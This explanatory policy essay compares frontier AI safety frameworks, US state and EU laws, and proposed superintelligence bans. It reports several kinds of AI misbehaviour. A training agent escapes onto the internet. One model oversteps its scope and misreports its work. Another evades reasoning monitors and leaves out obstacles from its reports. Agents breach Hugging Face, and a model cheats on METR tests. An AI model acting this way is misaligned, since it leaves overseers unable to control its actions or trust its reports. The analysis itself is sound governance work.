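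The wording seems to have stayed the same while its practical meaning changed. In April 2025, Critical meant that development had to halt because nobody knew what safeguards would be enough. From September 2026, it meant that a model needed OpenAI's strongest safeguards, and within eight weeks of Astra's designation the label applied to a cheap product for office work. If the safeguards are as good as OpenAI believes, the threshold worked as it should, and the company moved on once it had learned how to handle the danger. If they are not, the company has normalised a level it once treated as a reason to stop. The published documents fit both readings, because only OpenAI has declared the safeguards sufficient.

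OpenAI's practice became stricter in several ways the framework had not required, including the new monitoring and the isolation of research systems. A law copied from the April 2025 text would not have included those improvements, but it would have made it much harder for OpenAI to avoid the halt by reinterpreting the text.

### The September pause and the model that OpenAI shelved

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet, although the company's safety case had assumed that it could not. OpenAI ended that run. It then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences, according to the news agency IANS's report *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. IT之家 reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

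If there is evidence that safeguards are not working, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to stop everything else. So in this case OpenAI did more than it had promised, and no statute forced it to.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI had no capability threshold for this problem. The framework did require adequate safeguards against a Critical model acting on its own, and a tendency to exceed instructions bears on that. But an assistant that ignores the limits of its task is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel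 the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later gave the model as an example of holding back for safety, and an outsider cannot separate this motive from the commercial one.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A lack of honest reporting to the user was one of the problems OpenAI had found in 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on the shelved model, but these comparisons can't settle that because they are with the older GPT-6 Astra.

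The pauses lasted only days or weeks, and a replacement for the shelved model arrived within two months. These delays show that a leading company will accept a real but limited commercial loss to fix a problem it has found. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do if fixing the problem took a year or nobody knew how to do it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, summarises Anthropic's original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

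Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the latter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only remaining promises to delay are two in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

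| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at this level has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
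| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor at this level has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. It describes the situation that people who worry about a race have most in mind, and the old pledge would have applied there.

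Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post that accompanied the new policy. The company had expected its capability thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found them far more ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

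Anthropic also blamed slow progress in government and a political climate that favoured competitiveness. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

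The main argument in the policy itself is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is strong. A company with a tenth of the market cannot make the world safe by leaving it, and a promise that it would certainly break is worth little. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time by pointing to the others, and the company assessing the evidence for the conclusion is the one that benefits from it. Given time inconsistency, one would expect a company to abandon a promise when keeping it became burdensome, but Anthropic withdrew this one before then. That was at least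 candid, since governments and rivals now know not to rely on it.

OpenAI stopped important training twice within a few months and was releasing new flagship models again by November. This is limited evidence that a developer can survive a short unilateral pause. Anthropic was worried about long pauses, and there is no evidence on those.

The new policy is stricter in other respects. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, obtain an outside review. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors are just as dangerous, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can no longer approve the report on their own. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must approve it too. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve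 the choice of reviewers. Overall, the new policy requires Anthropic to explain more but commits it to less. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in a later edition.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model that is High or Critical in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

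Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. The clause could let OpenAI go down to 61%, but it would have to stay above the rival's 60% and be able to argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If every developer had the same clause, nobody could start a downward spiral, because each would have to stay above the others. But one careless developer without the clause is enough to lower the minimum for everybody. Anthropic's second promise in the table works in the opposite direction, since it ties the company to competitors who are all doing well.

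OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September accounts of Astra. But the framework also tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness can therefore affect an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause, and the framework does not clearly require an announcement in that case.

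### How far outsiders can check

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three top developers have, within two years, retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI makes this accusation without scoring the companies. Anthropic's own changelog supports the claim about Anthropic. For OpenAI, the evidence is the update that did not come in time, the arguable halt, and at least one pause that went beyond the framework.

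A numerical score for how well developers keep their promises would be hard to trust, though easy to produce. Anyone can check whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because that is a judgement about confidential tests. A scorecard limited to promises that outsiders can check would reward companies for paperwork, and one that included the rest would mostly reflect how much the scorer trusted the companies.

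Companies can also tighten or loosen a promise just as it begins to matter. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard, a package of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. That same month it narrowed the standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained, reasonably, that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. But a company under commercial pressure would also have offered an explanation, and outsiders would have had little evidence to tell the two cases apart.

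Even basic facts about who does this work can be disputed. In August the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintained that the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The public record is biased in more than one direction. Companies have good reason to announce that they held back a powerful model, and less reason to announce that they released a model over staff objections. But they may also drop models without telling anyone. Outsiders can see changes to a framework's public text, but usually not changes in how strictly a company applies it. Readers therefore cannot rank Anthropic and OpenAI by comparing the visible loosening at Anthropic with the visible restraint at OpenAI.

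Both companies also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. OpenAI explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks may therefore not cover their most demanding promises, depending on which document the duty applies to.

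Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties, rather than the developers themselves, eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate.

By November, staff at both companies were discussing whether some future models should ever be released to the public, according to a Brazilian report, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It cites Axios, which heard about the discussions from more than two dozen people. The unreleased models were stronger in mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control in internal tests. Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed a stage of training to improve security, but neither company announced a general halt. One option was to keep such models inside the laboratories. Anthropic pointed out that this does not remove the risk. The developer would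 also be making its most important choices where outsiders see least.

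## What do the laws in force fix, and what do they leave to the developer?

Developers wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary policies, but legislatures have begun to make such documents binding. California already requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, New York and Illinois will soon do the same, and the European Union asks for more. Four questions help show how much each law settles: who sets the capability threshold, who tests the model, who decides whether to release it, and who can stop the release.

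### California binds developers to their own rules

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also listed the ways a model might cause such an incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.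 But the developer chooses how capable a model must be before any safeguards apply, and it could set that threshold extremely high and still have described its approach.

Testing works in much the same way. The developer describes how it uses outside testers and discloses, for each new model, how far they were involved. It can apparently comply by disclosing that they were not involved at all. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

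The developer also decides whether to release a model. By launch day it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but no official has to read it first, and the Act gives no official the power to stop the launch. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered by the duty, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total could be higher, because the state laws do not clearly cap fines for a continuing breach, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

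A developer may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. Read literally, this lets a company relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The summary it publishes at launch might alert attentive readers, but the release would not breach the framework.

S.B. 53 is more precise about routine matters, where Kaplow's cost argument favours rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles part of the counting problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised but leaves open how to treat artificial training data.

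However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a full catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries, so any duty to report it probably depended on the fourth category.

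OpenAI seems to have seen the gap. In August it asked California to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had lobbied against S.B. 53 a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the new request might partly serve to hinder competitors, which may be true, but the requirement would still close the gap.

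### What California gave up

S.B. 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after S.B. 1047 in 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, and would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling it. It would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

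Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He also appointed a working group to study the subject, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. The group's report of June 2025 emphasised transparency, and S.B. 53 followed in September.

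The new law does not answer Newsom's main objection. It keeps a compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its heaviest duties fall on even fewer developers. The legislature dropped the standards that a court could have used to overrule a developer. A crude threshold does matter less when the duties behind it are light, but I suspect that strong industry opposition to S.B. 1047 explains more of the change than any new doubt about measuring compute.

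### New York passed a ban, then removed it

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025). The original version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or seriously criminal conduct by a model acting on its own.

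Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after negotiating a replacement text, which became law in March 2026. The final negotiations replaced much of the Act's wording with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

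| Subject | Version passed in June 2025 | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Unlawful if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones, to prevent an unreasonable risk | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Developer's own use of a model | Counts as deployment, except for training, testing and legal compliance | Does not count as deployment; the developer reports on its risk assessments |
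| Incidents to report | Include unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of controls, if they show an increased risk | Same four categories as California |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order | The Attorney General could seek one | The Act provides for none |

Under the original ban, the developer would still have decided first whether to release a model, and would not have needed a licence or anyone's permission. The Attorney General could have gone to court after the release, or before it if the office learned of the danger in time, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The ban would also have covered a dangerous model kept inside the company for ordinary work, as the third row of the table shows.

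The ban's weakness was that the Act defined critical harm but not unreasonable risk. According to a commentary on Mondaq, later regulation or litigation would have to define the term. A company facing a $10 million fine could reasonably complain that it didn't know what it had to do. But the amended law took the state's judgement out of the release decision altogether, rather than making the standard clearer.

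The record only partly explains this choice. Matching California spares developers a second set of duties, but California had no ban, so New York had to drop its own to match. CSIS also reports fierce opposition to an early requirement that developers use outside evaluators, which was later dropped from the New York bill. Across the states, CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed and that those that passed largely required what companies already did.

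New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make regulations, and the Act expressly allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office probably could not set a capability threshold by regulation, because the Act leaves thresholds to the developer.

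A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. The Act does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

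### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois also modeled the structure of its law on California's. S.B. 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have a framework and begin annual independent audits from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The filing requirement starts a year earlier, and the fines match New York's.

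Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework section. Audits should make it harder for a developer to write one thing and do another. But the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the developer's threshold is low enough, or to approve a release. If a developer commits to very little in its framework, an honest auditor may have to report that it has kept those commitments.

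### The European Union asks whether the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models as well. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSIS notes that the European rules also cover harms missing from the American laws, such as violations of rights and large-scale manipulation.

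These duties are mostly standards. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a company must determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. It normally starts by dividing each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For hacking, the tiers might range from finding simple flaws in small programs to breaking into a well-defended network without help.

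The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and why that is justified. After testing the model, it has to leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards work less well than expected. For example, if the results put a model just below the top hacking tier, a company that had allowed for a large error in its tests would have to treat the model as though it might already be in that tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it, and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

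The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable. One company might accept a one in 10,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe and another only one in a million, and the Code contains no figure that rules out either. But it requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no threshold for hacking when the company restricted Mythos, but a signatory of the Code needs criteria for that risk.

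Signatories must also justify their criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which receives each company's framework and a report on each model, normally by launch. The AI Act does not itself require outside evaluation, as CSIS points out, but the Code usually does, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

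A company therefore still decides first what risk is acceptable, but an official can later reject that decision, which no official can do under the three American Acts. The drawback is that developers don't know in advance what limit the Commission will set, and it may not set one often because its evaluation staff is small.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of S.B. 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model had triggered the High cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required special safeguards for such models against behaviour like deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

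OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. On that reading, a model could be very good at hacking and still not need the safeguards.

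No fine or official finding on the allegation is publicly known, so no authority has settled which reading is right. It is also unclear whether such an explanation only interprets a framework or materially changes it. The developer would have to publish and justify a material change.

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He then served an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered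 the public* (2026).

The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. The company said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

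The Associated Press account mentions no claim under S.B. 53. A prosecutor might prefer older law because S.B. 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation but no order to change how a company tests its models. S.B. 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a developer could fully follow its own framework and still lose a public nuisance case. S.B. 53 omits a general standard of care, but the Attorney General is now asking a court to apply something like one, four months after the breach.

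The shutdown clause has also returned in a weaker form. Newsom recently signed an executive order calling for research into a kill switch for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Does it pay to promise less?

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with identical safeguards. The first had promised not to release any model above a certain hacking score until two outside laboratories had approved its safeguards, but only one has. The second had promised "appropriate safeguards". Under S.B. 53, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although both releases put the public at equal risk. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to use the second's wording in its next framework.

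The incentive is real, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed what companies write. The ambiguous passage in OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, five months before S.B. 53 became law, so the duty to comply cannot have caused it. Anthropic replaced detailed testing requirements with more general ones in October 2024, also before the law existed. Less than two months after S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. That timing fits better with the incentive having had an effect, but the reasons Anthropic gave would have existed without any Californian law.

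The more important effect may be that both companies now keep separate compliance documents, which can be more cautious than their voluntary policies. But S.B. 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that sincerely meant its promise and later changed its mind would have a good defence.

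A vague framework is also risky for the developer. Customers and investors may distrust it, and an Attorney General could argue that a document with no identifiable threshold does not describe the developer's approach at all. New York's requirement for detail should strengthen that argument, at least slightly. But a developer can describe its procedures in detail and still leave the final judgement to its chief executive.

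On balance, the duty to follow one's own framework is worth having because it makes a specific promise harder to break quietly, but it gives a company little reason to make such a promise. To create that incentive, someone else must be able to reject the framework as inadequate, and of the four laws, only the European one clearly provides for this.

| Law | Who sets the capability threshold? | Who tests the model? | Who decides on release? | Who can stop it? |
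|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 (since January 2026) | The developer | The developer; outside testers are optional | The developer | Nobody under this Act; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, which must describe it in detail | The developer; outside testers are optional | The developer, after filing a disclosure statement | Nobody on safety grounds under this Act; the Attorney General can seek fines |
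| Illinois, S.B. 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The developer | The developer; an auditor checks compliance each year | The developer, after filing a disclosure statement | Nobody on safety grounds under this Act; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, for a signatory of the Code | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer, if it determines that the risk is acceptable | The Commission, which can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |

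## Could a statute name the capabilities that may not be released?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union leave developers to set their own capability thresholds. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would instead forbid anyone to build or deploy an AI system above a capability level described in the statute.

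### What the bills would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, defines the superintelligence to be banned as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

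The sponsors worded the first definition differently when they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that equalled good professionals in law, medicine and programming might meet the earlier wording but not this one.

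Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives more concrete criteria. According to the law firm, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The sponsors' release instead lists conducting unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that developers would have to remove under the supervision of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. A model that can break into secured systems would therefore be permanently illegal on the law firm's account, whereas on the sponsors' account its developer could repair it by removing that capability.

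That matters for the attack on Hugging Face, which helped to prompt the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill's announcement cited the attack. OpenAI's agents entered a secured system without permission, so they would meet the law firm's criterion. They probably would not meet the general definition, because a system can be very good at hacking without exceeding people in most domains.

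The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

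Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, reportedly plans a second bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, until Congress puts other protections in place. The bill would also criminalize deploying a model that destroys a civilian population. A court could apply this second prohibition without testing the model's abilities, but only after people had been killed.

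Neither bill is close to becoming law. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely pass, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

### The case for a ban

With a good statutory definition, a company would know where the limit is before it spends billions of dollars on training. Anthropic had no such notice in June, when the government acted against two of its models without an agreed threshold.

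The limit would also be the same for every company. An official who decides case by case can favor one company over another, and a company can offer something in return. Outsiders do not know what passed between OpenAI and the administration before the wide release of GPT-5.6. Under a ban, prosecutors would still choose whom to charge, but no official could lawfully permit a model that met the definition, so companies could not bargain for permission.

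The argument from competition is probably the strongest. A federal ban would bind every American rival on the same day, so Anthropic's objection to acting alone would be much weaker. The ban would not bind developers abroad, which is why the sponsors also want export controls and international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement.

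Some people inside the companies accept this reasoning. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". If the bad outcome is extinction, a limit may be justified even if it sometimes stops a harmless model.

Opponents think a ban would sacrifice much more. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. This is a serious objection to the general definition, since a system that exceeds people in most domains would presumably exceed them in medical research too. It has little force against a ban on the capability to help design nuclear weapons.

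All the advantages of a ban depend on whether a company, a prosecutor and a judge can agree on which models meet the definition. Two sets of test results from 2026 suggest that this would be hard.

### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that presents each puzzle and passes on the model's moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains as it works. The Foundation uses the lower score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models.

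If a statute had prohibited the release of any model that scored 90% or more, Astra would have been legal by a wide margin in one set-up and illegal in the other. Under the sponsors' phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", the higher score seems to be the one that counts, because changing the harness is an easy modification. A model's legality would then depend on the best harness anyone has written so far. A company could lawfully release a model in September and find in December that the unchanged model was over the limit. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it could not take them back.

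METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had a different problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated in some runs. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

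A legal limit of 40 hours, about one working week, would permit Sol under the first method and forbid it under the other two. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months, so the choice of scoring method could change the timing of the ban by that much.

When a model cheats on a capability test, neither counting the run as a failure nor counting it as a success is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a different task. For a law about keeping AI under control, counting cheating as failure also has a perverse result, because a model could stay below the legal limit by breaking the rules of the test.

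A legislature could write the harness and the scoring method into the statute. That would give companies clear notice again, but they could prepare for the named test, which might soon be as outdated as ExploitBench. The statute could instead refer to the highest score that a competent tester could obtain. This would close the gap between the two Astra results, but "competent" is a standard, and each side in a trial would bring its own expert to testify about what that score would be.

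Vagueness is a particular problem in a criminal law, because American courts will not enforce a criminal statute that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. One reason was that judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical case. A jury would find it harder to estimate whether a model could disempower humanity, because it would have no past cases to guide it. A criminal law against releasing such models would be easier to defend if it required proof that the developer knew what the model could do.

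Timing is also a problem, because a developer can measure a capability only once a model has it, and the bill forbids development as well as deployment. A company might therefore learn from testing that it had already broken the law, which would further strengthen the incentive to avoid testing. The sponsors seem to expect some late discoveries, since their new department would "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence.

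Another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would start with tests by having the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. After several years of official results, a legislature could probably write a better definition, but the most dangerous models might already have appeared by then.

### Compute, capability or expected harm

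Lawmakers who doubt that they can define a capability can instead set limits based on the amount of computation used in training or the harm a model is likely to cause. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses both criteria.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Each developer would identify its own capability thresholds, and a licensed private body would judge whether the largest companies' overall protection was adequate.

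Section 3(f) of the bill shows how hard it is to keep a compute threshold accurate. It requires an official in the Commerce Department to set the threshold that best captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware. But the official may only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

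If the computation needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, when the first review would be due. The official could correctly conclude that the threshold was four times too high but have no power to lower it. The restriction has a respectable purpose, since it stops an agency from extending the law to small developers that Congress meant to leave alone. However, it also means that the official can only raise the threshold, which exempts more models.

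Two hypothetical models show what each approach gets wrong. Model A is a large general assistant trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It solves 20% of the problems in an official hacking test, whatever tools it has. Model B is a smaller model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, many of them used to practice breaking into networks. It solves 45% of the problems with the official tools and 80% with tools that a well-funded criminal group could build.

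| Where the law draws the line | Model A, the large assistant | Model B, the small hacking specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 operations | Caught | Missed |
| Hacking score above 50%, official tools | Not caught | Missed |
| Hacking score above 50%, best available tools | Not caught | Caught |
| Expected deaths above 0.1 | Not caught | Depends on who gets access |

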